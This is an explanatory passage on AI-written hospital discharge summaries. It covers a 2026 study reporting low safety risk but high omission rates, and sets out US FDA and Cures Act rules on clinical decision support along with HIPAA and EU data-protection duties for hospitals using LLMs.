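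Grolleau's May 2026 study of AI-written summaries of hospital stays had a more favourable result. epocrates (2026) quotes its conclusion that such systems may enter active care "with minimal safety risk" and may reduce burnout. TechTarget reports that high omission rates remained the biggest obstacle. According to the study's title, physicians reported the safety outcomes, so those outcomes could not include an error that no physician noticed.

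### What regulators ask

In the United States, the rules depend on what a summariser is for. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support distinguishes software that counts as a medical device from software that does not. Code Labs Academy's *Evaluating Hallucinations and Clinical Safety in LLM‑Generated Summaries of Electronic Health Records*, a training company's article, advises developers to expect more scrutiny the more a tool guides action. A program that condenses old notes would therefore face less scrutiny than one that also recommends a treatment.

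The underlying law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on it. For a summary, clinicians would need to be able to trace a sentence to its source passage. The condition requires only that they be able to check, and the NYU Langone pilot suggests that many will not check closely.

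HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the European Union's data protection regulation restrict how hospitals handle patient data. Under these laws, a hospital that sends records to an outside company's LLM judge has to protect them as it would for the model that writes the summaries.

*U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) discusses certification rules from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, and an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI.
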